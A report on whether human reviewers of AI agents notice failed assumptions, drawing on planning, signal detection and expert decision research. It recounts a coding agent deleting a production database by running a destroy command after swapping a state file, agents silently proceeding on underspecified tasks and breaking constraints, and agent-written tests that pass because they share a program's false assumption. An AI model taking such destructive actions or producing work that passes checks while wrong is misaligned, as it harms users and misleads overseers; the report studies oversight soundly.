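# Do human overseers notice when an assumption behind an AI decision has failed?

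## What it means to track an assumption, and how to measure it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. This is a demanding standard, because an attentive person may still prevent no harm. With AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a command line), oversight often means that the agent asks for permission and a person, the overseer or reviewer, approves or rejects its proposal. On this basis, OpenAI promised users of ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025 that they were "always in control". Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, consider this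 promise often hollow. The practice relies on the belief that a competent reviewer will notice when something the decision depends on is not true.

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book dinner on Friday with someone she has just met. The agent proposes a well-reviewed seafood restaurant, with a patio table at eight and a price within her budget. She checks that the date, price and address are correct, and approves. But her guest turns out to be allergic to seafood. Rereading the proposal would not have revealed the problem, because nobody had written down the assumption that the guest could eat seafood. This example adapts one from Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, in which the planner runs into the same problem without using an AI.

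### Critical and failed assumptions

Every plan makes many assumptions, and most of them don't matter. RAND, an American research institute, developed a useful vocabulary for sorting them as part of assumption-based planning, a method it devised for the US Army's thirty-year plans, which look too far ahead for extrapolating from trends to work well. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) call an assumption important "if its negation would lead to significant changes" in an organisation's plans. Their method has five steps. Planners list the important assumptions, identify which could fail within the period of the plan, and choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption weakening. They then look for ways to shore up the assumption and ways to prepare in case it fails anyway. For the dinner, a forecast of rain is a signpost for the patio table, phoning ahead for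 a reservation shores up the plan, and asking a neighbour about borrowing a car prepares for a breakdown.

Dewar's book separates two properties that people easily run together. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan's success rests heavily on it, and vulnerable if events could plausibly overturn it. That the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing for any dinner for two. On a first date it is also vulnerable, while for a spouse's birthday it is pretty solid. The nasty surprises come from assumptions that are load-bearing, vulnerable and unstated, and experienced planners leave these unstated too. In late 2000 Dewar's team pointed out to the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans assumed an endless boom. The man was taken aback, and the market turned before the company had thought the matter through. (This is an anecdote from the method's inventor, so it illustrates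 the problem better than it proves the cure.)

In this report, an assumption is critical if a decision takes it to be true and, if it were false, the decision would be wrong or would need to change. RAND's planners, who were looking decades ahead, used a similar definition but limited assumptions to claims about the future. The reviewer of an AI agent depends just as much on claims about the present, such as which database a command will touch, so our definition includes them. It leaves out vulnerability because a decision can depend entirely on an assumption that almost never fails, though vulnerability does affect how closely an assumption should be watched.

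A critical assumption has failed if it was false from the start or became false while someone was carrying out the plan. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018), which draw on the work of the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, make the same distinction in aviation between assumptions that were "originally incorrect" and those that "became incorrect over time". Reviewers of AI also assume that the AI advising them is reliable on the task. This assumption deserves separate treatment because it determines whether the reviewer checks anything else.

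One engineer encountered all of these in a single evening. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev recounts how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the platform behind his online courses in February 2026. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a record, the state file, of what already exists. He assumed the state file was stored online, but this was false from the start because the file was on his old laptop. Terraform found no record and began to build everything a second time. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to remove the duplicates, and fetched the old state file for comparison. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, since Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought "that looked logical", and it presumably was while the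 state file listed only duplicates. But the agent had meanwhile replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the real platform. The command therefore deleted the platform and two and a half years of students' work, which Amazon restored a day later. As for the assumption about the adviser, Grigorev concludes that he "over-relied on the AI agent".

### The steps of tracking

To track an assumption, an overseer has to know that the decision depends on it, know what would show it to be false, look for that sign, and interpret it correctly. Someone then has to act. Gaube and colleagues describe most of this sequence for AI oversight: the relevant cues must be available, the overseer must detect and interpret them, and the overseer must have the capacity to intervene and an intervention that would work. Their sequence starts with the cue, but it seems right to start one step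 earlier, with knowing that the decision depends on the assumption, because people seldom look for evidence about a question they don't know is open.

Agents give them little help with that first step. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that search the literature and write reports, giving them research questions both in full and with details such as the population or the technical terms removed. On the questions with the most detail removed, GPT-5.4, now an older OpenAI model, went ahead without any sign of noticing the gap in 55 to 74% of runs, depending on the set of questions. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, another agent wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the study, the citations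 supported the agents' claims about as well as they did for the full questions, so checking the references would not have revealed the problem. Runs in which an agent stated its assumption and carried on often lost more quality than runs in which it noticed nothing, perhaps because the gaps it noticed were worse, but a stated assumption at least gives the reader something to check.

The problem also affects agents that act. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on incompletely described tasks. When a constraint was missing or ambiguous, the rate of finished tasks fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the rate of compliance with constraints fell by 73 points. An overseer would still have had finished work to approve, but that work broke a rule the instructions had not made clear. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent shares a user's notes with a slight acquaintance and leaves the setting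 at "Full Access".

An overseer can know the assumption and still have no usable sign that it has failed. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes how, before the 1984 gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, staff turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool and raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, which removed the early warning. In Grigorev's case there was a sign, because the agent visibly unpacked the archive, but he did not notice it.

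Checking an agent's trace, the record of its steps, is hard work. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the trace ran to 7,230 words. Participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) complained that important moments were hard to find in agents' logs because the text was dense and uniform.

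Interpreting a sign correctly is a separate step, and Grigorev managed it once that evening. He saw that the long list of new resources made no sense for infrastructure that already existed, and he stopped the agent. At Bhopal, the company failed at the last step, acting on the warnings. An audit two years before the accident had recorded broken safety devices and most of the practices that led to the release, but the company never made sure that anyone fixed them. Leveson concludes that detection needs a management process behind it. She also cautions that people may recognise warning signs only in hindsight. This caution applies to Grigorev's account too, since he wrote it knowing which line of the log mattered.

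### What the reviewer is approving

How far an overseer can get through these steps depends on what they can see on the screen. An overseer who approves single actions judges one command at a time, and Terraform's "destroy" command looks the same whichever state file is loaded. An overseer who approves a whole plan sees more and has a fair chance of catching an assumption that is false at the outset, but the approval comes too early to catch one that fails an hour later.

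A reviewer who approves a finished output can also miss an unsound assumption because the output may contain no error. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those results across the flies. Instead, it assumed that one fly could represent the group. By luck, that fly's speed was close to the group's mean, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. It was "numerically right but methodologically wrong," in the words of the case study.

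Of these positions, only watching a run lets a person see an assumption fail midway, and the person has to notice it at the agent's pace. Grigorev was watching, but according to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so he let the command go ahead without ever clicking "approve". His case is therefore weak evidence about what people do when a prompt asks for their approval. A person who can interrupt a run may still not control it effectively. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

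### Hit rates, false alarms and approval rates

Suppose a reviewer judges many proposals and someone else knows which are faulty. The base rate is the share of all proposals that are faulty. The hit rate is the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer rejects. The hit rate and false alarm rate come from signal detection theory, a theory of judgments made on noisy evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to overseers.

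It takes both rates to describe a reviewer, because anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by rejecting everything. A test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion", as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it. The theory therefore separates the ability to tell faulty cases from sound ones, called sensitivity, from the general readiness to reject. With H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate and Φ⁻¹ for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, sensitivity is

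$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

A reviewer who rejects at random has the same H and F, and so a d′ of zero.

Now take 1,000 proposals, of which 50 rest on a failed assumption, and a reviewer with a false alarm rate of 3%. Of the 950 sound proposals this reviewer approves about 921. If the hit rate is 40%, the reviewer stops 20 of the faulty ones and approves 30, so about 3.2% of everything approved is faulty. With a hit rate of 90% only 5 get through, about 0.5%. In general, with b for the base rate, the faulty share of approved proposals is

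$$\frac{b(1-H)}{b(1-H) + (1-b)(1-F)}$$

and the denominator is the approval rate.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate | Faulty share of approved proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 3% | about 95% | about 3.2% |
| Strong | 90% | 3% | about 93% | about 0.5% |
| Rejects 5% at random | 5% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5% |

The strong reviewer lets through a sixth as many faulty proposals as the weak one, but their approval rates differ by less than three percentage points. The reviewer who rejects at random has nearly the same approval rate as the weak reviewer and contributes nothing. So nobody can judge the quality of review from an approval rate alone, including the high approval rates of deployed coding agents. The base rate of faulty proposals matters as much as the reviewer. If only 1% of proposals were faulty, about 0.6%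 of the weak reviewer's approved work would be faulty, nearly as low as the strong reviewer's share when 5% of proposals are faulty.

How readily a reviewer should reject a proposal depends on the base rate of faulty proposals and the stakes. At a base rate of 5%, there are 19 sound proposals for every faulty one. If a needless rejection is as bad as a missed fault, the reviewer should reject only on evidence at least 19 times as likely to appear with a faulty proposal as with a sound one. Far weaker evidence is enough when missing a fault could result in a deleted database.

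Some studies define "hit" and "false alarm" differently, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing results. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, but only includes cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. Under these definitions, but without that restriction, the weak reviewer in the table would have a hit rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 60%.

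### Why studies count missed errors

Most experiments on oversight measure whether people catch errors, and few measure whether they track assumptions. Errors are easier to study because an experimenter can plant one, knowing the right answer, and count who rejects it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* uses the grading of students' work partly because it allows a clean test of whether people accept, revise or override a machine's judgment. Experimenters have no answer key for what a reviewer is assuming. Asking directly would also spoil the measurement, since a question like "are you assuming that the guest eats fish?" points out the assumption that the reviewer was supposed to notice unaided.

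Errors and failed assumptions don't always occur together. An agent can make an arithmetic mistake when all its assumptions hold, and in the fruit fly case an assumption failed but the answer was correct. A missed error shows that the review failed, but usually not at which step. The reviewer may never have thought of the assumption, or may have seen a sign that it had failed and misread it. A caught error doesn't necessarily show that the reviewer noticed a failed assumption either, because they may have redone the work and got a different answer. It seems reasonable to treat a low detection rate for errors visible in the output as evidence that reviewers also miss failed assumptions, since finding those often takes information from outside the output. For the same reason, a high detection rate is much weaker evidence that reviewers notice failed assumptions.

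Experimenters also have a reason to plant many faults, because at a base rate of 1% a participant would have to judge 1,000 proposals to see ten faulty ones. The hit rates from such experiments may carry over to ordinary use, though people may look harder when faults are common. The share of approved work that was faulty depends directly on how many faults the experimenter planted, so it does not carry over.

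## Interviews with experts about real incidents

Experimenters who plant a fault can count how many people catch it, but they learn less about how people come to suspect real problems in their own work. Since the 1980s, researchers in naturalistic decision making have studied this by asking firefighters, nurses, pilots and naval officers about hard cases from their careers. They try to reconstruct what these people saw and when they began to worry. Hardly any of this work involves AI, but it includes some of the most detailed descriptions of an expert noticing that an assumption has failed.

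In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein trace the field back to research on chess masters, who often see a strong move at once because they recognise tens of thousands of patterns. The field became a movement after the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the US Navy started a research programme on decisions under stress. Its researchers set out to study experienced people facing unclear goals, little time and high stakes, whereas laboratory studies of decisions had mostly used well-defined problems.

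### The critical decision method

The field's main tool is the critical decision method, an interview about a single incident. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, describe it as four passes over the same events. The interviewer first helps the expert choose a complex incident in which skill made a difference. Together they then put the events on a timeline and mark the points at which the expert had to make a decision. On the third pass, the interviewer asks in detail what the expert knew, noticed and was trying to achieve at each of these points. On the last pass, the interviewer asks what-if questions, such as how a beginner would have interpreted the same scene.

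Interviewers ask people what information they remember using, not why they decided as they did, because people explain their own decisions unreliably. For example, nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. When asked about particular babies, they described a list of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, which is reassuring but doesn't show how often the nurses' predictions were correct.

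Memory can distort an expert's account of an incident, and the expert already knows how the incident ended. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004), in *Problem detection*, therefore treat the interviews as "a source of hypotheses" rather than as accurate accounts of what happened.

### Recognition and surprise

In the mid-1980s, Gary Klein asked fire crew commanders about the most difficult fires they had fought. The commanders said they hardly ever compared options, although his team had expected experience to reduce the number they compared, perhaps to two. These interviews led to the recognition-primed decision model, which Klein describes in *Naturalistic Decision Making* (1993).

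In the model, a commander who recognises a type of fire also knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and how crews usually respond. The commander imagines carrying out the usual response and tries to fix it if the imagined version goes wrong. The commander accepts the first response that seems workable, and considers another only if the fix fails.

Experts notice a failed assumption when events don't match their expectations. If a fire doesn't behave as that type of fire should, the commander may have misread it, and so looks for more information and reassesses. Someone with no expectations can't notice such a mismatch. During the 1991 Gulf War, a US naval commander received a report that Iraq had fired an Exocet missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew. If the report were true, every other ship in the area should have been sending messages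 about the missile, but he noticed that none were. He concluded, correctly, that the report was probably wrong.

In 1988, two Iranian F-4 fighters circled closer and closer to a US cruiser in the Persian Gulf. One locked its fire-control radar onto either the cruiser or the ship it was escorting, which would have justified firing at the fighters. The cruiser's commander tried to imagine a pilot who meant to attack making himself so conspicuous, and couldn't, so he decided that the pilots were only harassing him. He also told his crew to watch for a sudden turn away, which would suggest that a fighter had released a missile, and he set a minimum distance at which he was prepared to fire. The fighters eventually left. This is a very good example of tracking an assumption, because the commander knew that holding fire depended on the pilots' intentions, knew what would show that he had misjudged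 them, and had people looking for it.

Researchers have since reported that tank platoon leaders, commercial pilots and design engineers decide in the same way. Klein's group also tested one of the model's predictions by asking chess players of medium ability to think aloud about positions. The first moves they mentioned were far better than chance. This supports the claim that experience brings good options to mind, but the study didn't test whether people notice when an expectation fails, as overseers must.

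A person who reviews an AI agent's proposal also enters this process halfway, after the agent has read the situation and picked a response. Klein wrote in 1993 that people who recognise a situation themselves can use their experience to judge the strengths and weaknesses of the response it brings to mind, but people who get the response from a decision support system probably lack this background. It seems likely that they also lack the expectations that would alert them when the plan starts to fail.

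### Two nurses and one sick baby

Klein and colleagues studied how people first become concerned that events are taking a bad turn, which often happens before they can name the problem. They reviewed more than 1,000 incidents from earlier projects. The people interviewed in those projects included 19 neonatal nurses, 37 weather forecasters, 26 fireground commanders, naval officers and air traffic controllers. The team also conducted eight new interviews, five with wildland firefighters about when to retreat to a safety zone and three with surgeons about when to switch from keyhole to open surgery while removing a gallbladder.

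Their central case comes from a neonatal ward. Near the end of a shift, an experienced nurse walked past a baby in an incubator and noticed that its skin was mottled and a bad colour, and its belly was slightly rounded. She checked the chart, saw that the baby's temperature was unstable, and found that a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding. The trainee looking after the baby said it seemed sleepy. The experienced nurse immediately fetched the doctor, who put the baby on antibiotics. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

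The trainee had noticed the temperature dropping and turned up the heat in the incubator. She thought the readings meant that the baby was getting cold, but her supervisor took them to mean that it was getting sick. In tracking the assumption, the trainee had looked for the sign and seen it, but she misinterpreted it.

Klein and colleagues use this case to argue that the hard part of recognising a problem is appreciating the discrepancies in the first place. They are disputing a model that Cowan published in 1986 without data from real incidents, in which people recognise a problem once small discrepancies between what they observe and what they want add up past a threshold. The trainee could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin if someone had asked her. But she didn't have in mind the idea of a baby with sepsis, which connected the skin, the bleeding and the temperature. Her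 supervisor saw the skin as a sign of trouble at first glance, and so looked for the other signs.

They conclude that detecting a problem often amounts to reinterpreting the situation. They admit that this sounds circular, because some of the signs that give a person reason to worry are visible only to someone who is already worried. They answer that noticing a subtle cue and reinterpreting the situation may be the same mental act.

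The case against the threshold seems weaker than the two nurses' examples suggest. Klein and colleagues deliberately concentrated on subtle cues, where expertise was bound to matter, and they accept that people also respond to glaring signs. They write that none of their cases fits the idea that discrepancies accumulate until they reach a threshold, but one comes close. A nurse suspected that a very premature baby's fine tremors were seizures, and the doctors disagreed. The tremors grew more frequent and stronger, and the baby's oxygen level fell with each one. By the third night she had persuaded one of the doctors, and the baby turned out to have a serious bleed. The nurse recognised the problem early, as the new theory would predict, but the doctor seems to have become convinced only as the evidence accumulated. A defender of the threshold could also argue that experts give a sign such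 as mottled skin enough weight to cross the threshold at once, and interviews can't easily settle whether they do.

The interviews also can't show how often experts notice a problem, because people remember the babies they saved. A nurse who missed a baby's illness has no story to tell unless somebody else discovered it, and a nurse who raised a false alarm may not think it worth telling. Even the story of the two nurses is the experienced nurse's version. Klein and colleagues didn't set out to count anything, but they mention that the nurse was already on the alert for trouble in half of the neonatal cases. This plausibly helped, but to know, we would need to find out how often nurses are just as alert on shifts when nothing happens, and how often alert nurses miss things.

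If the nurse remembered the case correctly, it shows that a person can have the important data in front of them and not see the problem. This is a reason to doubt that showing reviewers an AI agent's complete trace will be enough for oversight.

### Frames and explaining away

The data/frame theory extends this account beyond the moment of first suspicion to the whole process of making sense of events. A frame is a person's current account of a situation, such as a story, a map or a diagnosis, which they use to decide which facts matter. *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, an article on the theory, describes "a two-way street" in which a few early facts suggest a frame, and the frame then guides what else the person looks for and how they interpret it.

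Sieck and colleagues distinguish six things that people do with frames. As long as the facts fit, people elaborate the frame by adding detail. When a fact doesn't fit, they may question the frame, which is how noticing a failed assumption starts. They may also compare the frame with rivals, preserve it by explaining the fact away, replace it with a better one, or look for one if they have none that works.

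Grigorev's Terraform incident fits this description fairly well. He thought of the job as clearing up duplicates, so a command to destroy what Terraform had created looked like part of it. His screen showed the agent unpacking the old archive, but that step didn't fit his understanding of the job.

People also explain facts away in everyday situations. In an informal pilot study, researchers at Klein's company described 14 times they had got lost while driving. Sieck and colleagues call it "bending the map" when people find reasons why their surroundings don't match where they believe they are.

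Klein and colleagues suspect that each such excuse strengthens the frame. They predict that conclusive evidence will have less effect if it follows a series of minor anomalies, because the person will be used to explaining them away. The frame should eventually collapse all at once, but until then the person may hold on to it despite the evidence, which is fixation. They left this prediction for others to test. If it holds for AI oversight, a reviewer who has accepted five small oddities in an agent's run is less likely to notice a sixth, even if it is decisive.

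Yet explaining evidence away is sometimes right. Another nurse in the collection was looking after a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking. She thought the baby's blood sugar was low, but a test strip showed a value between 45 and 90, and only a value below 45 counted as critical. She repeated the test several times, and wondered whether the strips were faulty or whether she had washed the blood off with hot water instead of cold. When a laboratory test came back, the value was 25. Had the laboratory agreed with the strips, her behaviour would have looked like fixation. The theory describes what she did equally well in both cases, so an overseer can't use it to decide when to trust a frame and when to give it up. Even before the laboratory result, though, it counted in her favour that she kept asking for a better test, which could have proved her wrong.

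Sieck and colleagues studied how experts and novices differ in handling frames. They showed six experts and six novices in US Army information operations a series of situation reports adapted from peacekeeping in Bosnia. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, and people leaving the camp carried the disease to another. The clues arrived one by one among irrelevant messages. Experts and novices used the same kinds of reasoning, but the experts found more connections. They were also more likely to question the quality of a report, while novices tended to take reports at face value and to dismiss important ones as noise.

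This study was small, the scenarios weren't evenly balanced between the groups, and the two coders settled their disagreements by discussion, so the differences are suggestive at best. But it compared experts with novices on prepared material, where the researchers knew which clues mattered. The experts' advantage seems to have come more from their greater knowledge of such situations than from a better general method of thinking. If so, it would be hard to carry over into an unfamiliar field.

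### Klein's reply to the study of biases

The rival heuristics and biases tradition began with work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky around 1970. It attributes many errors to mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes mislead people in predictable ways. For example, people may look for evidence that confirms a hypothesis and neglect evidence that could refute it. If experts share these habits, their experience offers limited protection against failed assumptions.

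Klein argued in 1993 that this research was of little practical use. To demonstrate a shortcut, experimenters had to design problems on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and a long series of such demonstrations made people look like poor decision makers in general. Klein asked how much harm the shortcuts do outside the laboratory. In one study of doctors diagnosing pneumonia, a bias in their estimates had little effect on patients. A doctor might miss one case a year because of the bias, and would correct the mistake when the patient failed to improve. Some biases also shrank when researchers changed the experiment. For example, people who had ignored the stated probabilities began to use them once they could watch an experimenter draw slips of paper at random.

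Klein also reported on interviews with firefighters, airline pilots and intensive care nurses, which covered about 450 decision points from their work. The interviewees admitted to making the wrong choice at 25 of them, and Klein attributed 21 of these errors to a lack of experience. One fireground commander, for instance, judged a fire controllable because he hadn't realised that the type of construction made the whole building vulnerable to a small fire.

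The 25 errors out of 450 include only those that people recognised and were willing to admit, so 6% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate. Lack of experience is also too easy an explanation, because almost anyone who now understands a mistake can say that they lacked the relevant experience when they made it. A person who fell for a bias would rarely know. The tally is only weak evidence against the idea that experts' errors are mostly failures of logic.

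Klein's strongest example is the Vincennes. The aircraft approaching the ship was an airliner climbing after take-off, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Several behavioural scientists told a congressional subcommittee that decision biases were to blame, and on one version of this view the crew saw a descent because they expected an attack. Klein points instead to the display, which gave the altitude as a four-digit number among other numbers on a side screen and showed no trend. A crew member might have had to watch it for five to ten seconds to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew may also have called up the wrong track number and read the altitude of another aircraft that was descending.

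Klein's explanation is partly speculative, as is the bias explanation, but it suggests what to fix. It is less reassuring about expert judgment. Klein thinks the captain of the Vincennes was probably trying out stories to see which one fitted the facts, as the commander with the F-4s had done in the same waters the same year. The story of a hostile fighter fitted all the information he had, including a false report that the aircraft was descending. His missiles killed the 290 people aboard an airliner. If Klein is right, even without bias, an expert can miss a false assumption by reasoning sensibly from the information on the screen and from the crew, and reviewers of AI agents depend on their screens at least as much.

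### When to trust a reviewer's intuition

Kahneman and Klein later spent several years examining their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. Both accept that some professionals have remarkable intuitions, while others are only confident in theirs. They define skilled intuition as recognition. It requires an environment regular enough to contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening or will happen, and a person who has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

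Neonatal nurses and fireground commanders meet both conditions reasonably well. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, and decades of experience won't help them. People also can't tell which kind of intuition they are having by how confident they feel, because confidence depends more on how consistent the available information is than on how good it is. Skill can also vary by task within one profession. Auditors, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

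Kahneman and Klein wrote long before today's AI agents, so applying their conditions to the people who review agents takes some guesswork. Some of the cues these reviewers see are reliable. A command that deletes data is a good reason for alarm, and code that doesn't compile fails every time. The cues to a failed assumption are less reliable. A reviewer who had learned to judge reports by their references would have had no warning in the tests by Wen and colleagues, and the proposal in the seafood dinner case contained no cue at all. Developers also replace their models often, and a reviewer's intuition about one model's mistakes may not apply to the next.

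Faults may also be rare. Kahneman and Klein regard loan defaults as hard to predict by judgment because so few borrowers default. But rarity alone doesn't prevent people from learning. Nurses learn to recognise sepsis even though most babies on a ward aren't developing it at any given moment. An untreated baby with sepsis soon becomes visibly sicker, which helps the nurses learn.

Reviewers of AI agents get worse feedback. In the earlier example, about 97% of the weak reviewer's approvals turn out fine, compared with 95% for someone who approves everything, so even if every fault were eventually discovered, the reviewer would find it hard to learn from experience that they were doing badly. Some faults are never discovered, as with the fruit fly whose speed happened to be close to the group's average. Reviewers also learn little from rejections, because people seldom carry out a rejected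 plan to see whether it would have worked.

Feedback can even strengthen a false belief. Kahneman and Klein recount the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, infecting them and making his hunches come true. An agent that writes both a program and its tests could mislead a reviewer in a milder way. If both share a false assumption, the tests pass, and the reviewer learns to trust the program.

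By these standards, a person who reviews many small changes of the same kind, and sees within minutes whether they work, could become very good at noticing failed assumptions. Someone who approves a wide variety of plans, whose assumptions may fail weeks later or without anyone noticing, probably couldn't, even with deep knowledge of the subject. A biologist may know all about fruit flies but have no practice in guessing how an agent will average their speeds. But Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an unusual case as a mark of true expertise, so subject knowledge should help when a failed assumption produces a visibly odd result.

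The conditions apply only to intuition. A reviewer without trustworthy intuitions can still find a failed assumption by stopping to ask what the plan depends on and checking it. But people often skip such checks when an answer feels right, and an agent's proposal gives them an answer before they have thought about the question. In 2004, Klein and colleagues raised a similar concern, hypothesising that people who receive a computer's appraisal of a situation will detect the early signs of a problem more slowly than people who have to build their own picture of it.

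## Simulator and accident studies of experts who kept to a wrong assessment

Klein's interviews mostly covered problems that an expert noticed in time. Accident investigators start from cases in which nobody noticed the problem in time, and researchers with simulators can give many experts the same fault and see who notices it. In both kinds of study, trained people have kept to a wrong assessment for minutes or hours despite having evidence against it in front of them.

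### Fixation and its three patterns

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) defines fixation as sticking to a wrong judgment or course of action "in the face of opportunities to revise". The behaviour has to persist over time, and there must have been signs that could have changed the person's mind. Someone who lacks the knowledge to interpret those signs isn't fixated. The first assessment is usually reasonable given what people know at that stage, but they keep it after later evidence stops fitting. In terms of the data/frame theory, people who fixate preserve a frame for too long.

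Experts are especially likely to keep to a wrong assessment in garden-path problems, where the early signs point strongly to a plausible but wrong answer, and the signs of the right answer come later and are usually weaker. Reasoning that usually works then leads a competent person to the wrong answer.

In 1990, Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three patterns of fixation. In one, "everything but that", people consider many explanations but never the right one. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, describe a heart operation that seems to fit this pattern, although they don't assign it to one. The patient's blood pressure was high, so a physician started a pump to deliver a drug that lowers it. A closed valve was blocking the line, and the pump sounded an alarm because its sensor detected no drops. The physician opened the valve, but the drug then flowed too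 fast to form separate drops, and the same alarm sounded again. The blood pressure was now falling, so the physician pressed "off", and the team began looking for the cause of the low pressure.

The button cut the power to the pump but didn't stop the flow. The team took "off" to mean that no drug was reaching the patient, so they ruled out the pump. They noticed the nearly empty bag only when someone went to hang a different drug next to it. The patient came to no harm, because the team had treated the low blood pressure correctly without knowing its cause. This is a borderline case of fixation, since an aluminium shield hid the shrinking bag and the sensor covered the chamber where the team could have seen the flow.

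In the pattern called "this and nothing else", people keep repeating one action or rechecking one reading without making progress. In 2005, Elaine Bromiley went into a British hospital for a routine sinus operation. After she lost consciousness, her doctors couldn't get enough oxygen into her lungs. Two anaesthetists and a surgeon, all senior, spent about twenty minutes trying to pass a tube down her throat. A nurse brought the equipment for opening the windpipe through the neck and told them it was there, but they didn't use it. Bromiley died thirteen days later. The doctors' plan depended on the assumption that the next attempt would succeed, and each failure was evidence against it.

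The third pattern is "everything is OK", in which people fail to react to signs of trouble or explain them away. In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators knew the plant was in trouble, but they believed this valve had closed. A light on their panel seemed to confirm it, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The pipe from the valve was much hotter than normal, the pressure in the reactor was low, and the water level in the building's sump was high. The operators attributed the hot pipe to leftover heat. They relied more on a gauge that showed a high water level in the system, which steam bubbles had pushed up. They had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they shut down the pumps that were replacing the lost water, and the top of the reactor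 core was eventually left dry. In the operators' defense, about a hundred alarms were sounding at once.

Machteld Van der Vlugt and Peter Wieringa point out that the same behaviour can look like fixation or good sense, depending on what the observer knows about the situation (in Johnson, ed., 2002, *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control*). A calm operator who does nothing is behaving correctly if nothing is wrong. Van der Vlugt and Wieringa also doubt the usual explanation for fixation, that complex situations overload people's limited capacity to think, because fixation occurs in simple situations too.

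### Who corrects a wrong diagnosis

The best-known figures on self-correction come from a 1984 study in which Woods analysed 99 simulated nuclear plant emergencies, with 23 experienced crews dealing with eight kinds of event. The crews caught about half of their mistakes in carrying out actions, such as operating the wrong control, but none of their own wrong diagnoses. Some of the wrong diagnoses were discovered, but only when someone from outside took a new look at the situation.

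Woods and colleagues later reported, a little more cautiously, that across several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies, wrong assessments were corrected "primarily" by crew members who brought a fresh point of view. It seems safe to say that crews rarely corrected a wrong diagnosis without such help, though "never" may be too strong.

The accident at Three Mile Island followed this course. More than two hours after it began, a shift supervisor who had just arrived suspected that the relief valve was leaking and had a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak. He had much the same instruments as the people who had been there all night.

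Incident reports from everyday aviation offer some support. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analysed incidents that American pilots and controllers had reported to a confidential database. Pilots seemed to catch most of their slips, where they intended the right action but did something else. When a pilot had forgotten an action or formed a wrong intention, an air traffic controller usually had to step in. This makes sense, because a slip soon produces something the pilot didn't expect, while a pilot with a wrong intention gets the result he was trying for. The comparison is rough, though, because few pilots will report a slip they corrected within seconds.

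A fresh observer may do better partly because they haven't spent an hour explaining away oddities. They may also have different information, which probably accounts for much of the controllers' success. A controller whose radar shows an aircraft at the wrong altitude can tell that something is wrong even without an open mind.

None of these studies measured how often fresh observers raise false alarms. Every simulated emergency contained a real fault, so a newcomer who doubted everything would have looked perceptive. A newcomer who talks a crew out of a correct diagnosis could do serious damage, so we would need to know how often that happens before concluding that fresh observers have better judgment overall.

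A person who reviews an AI agent's work could be a fresh observer in this sense, because they didn't help form the agent's assessment. But they usually learn about the situation from the agent's own account, so they may start with the agent's interpretation. A reviewer who has followed the run for an hour, approving each step, is probably no longer a fresh observer. Reviewers seem most likely to keep the advantage if they look at the evidence before reading the agent's conclusion, or have a separate source of information, as the controller does.

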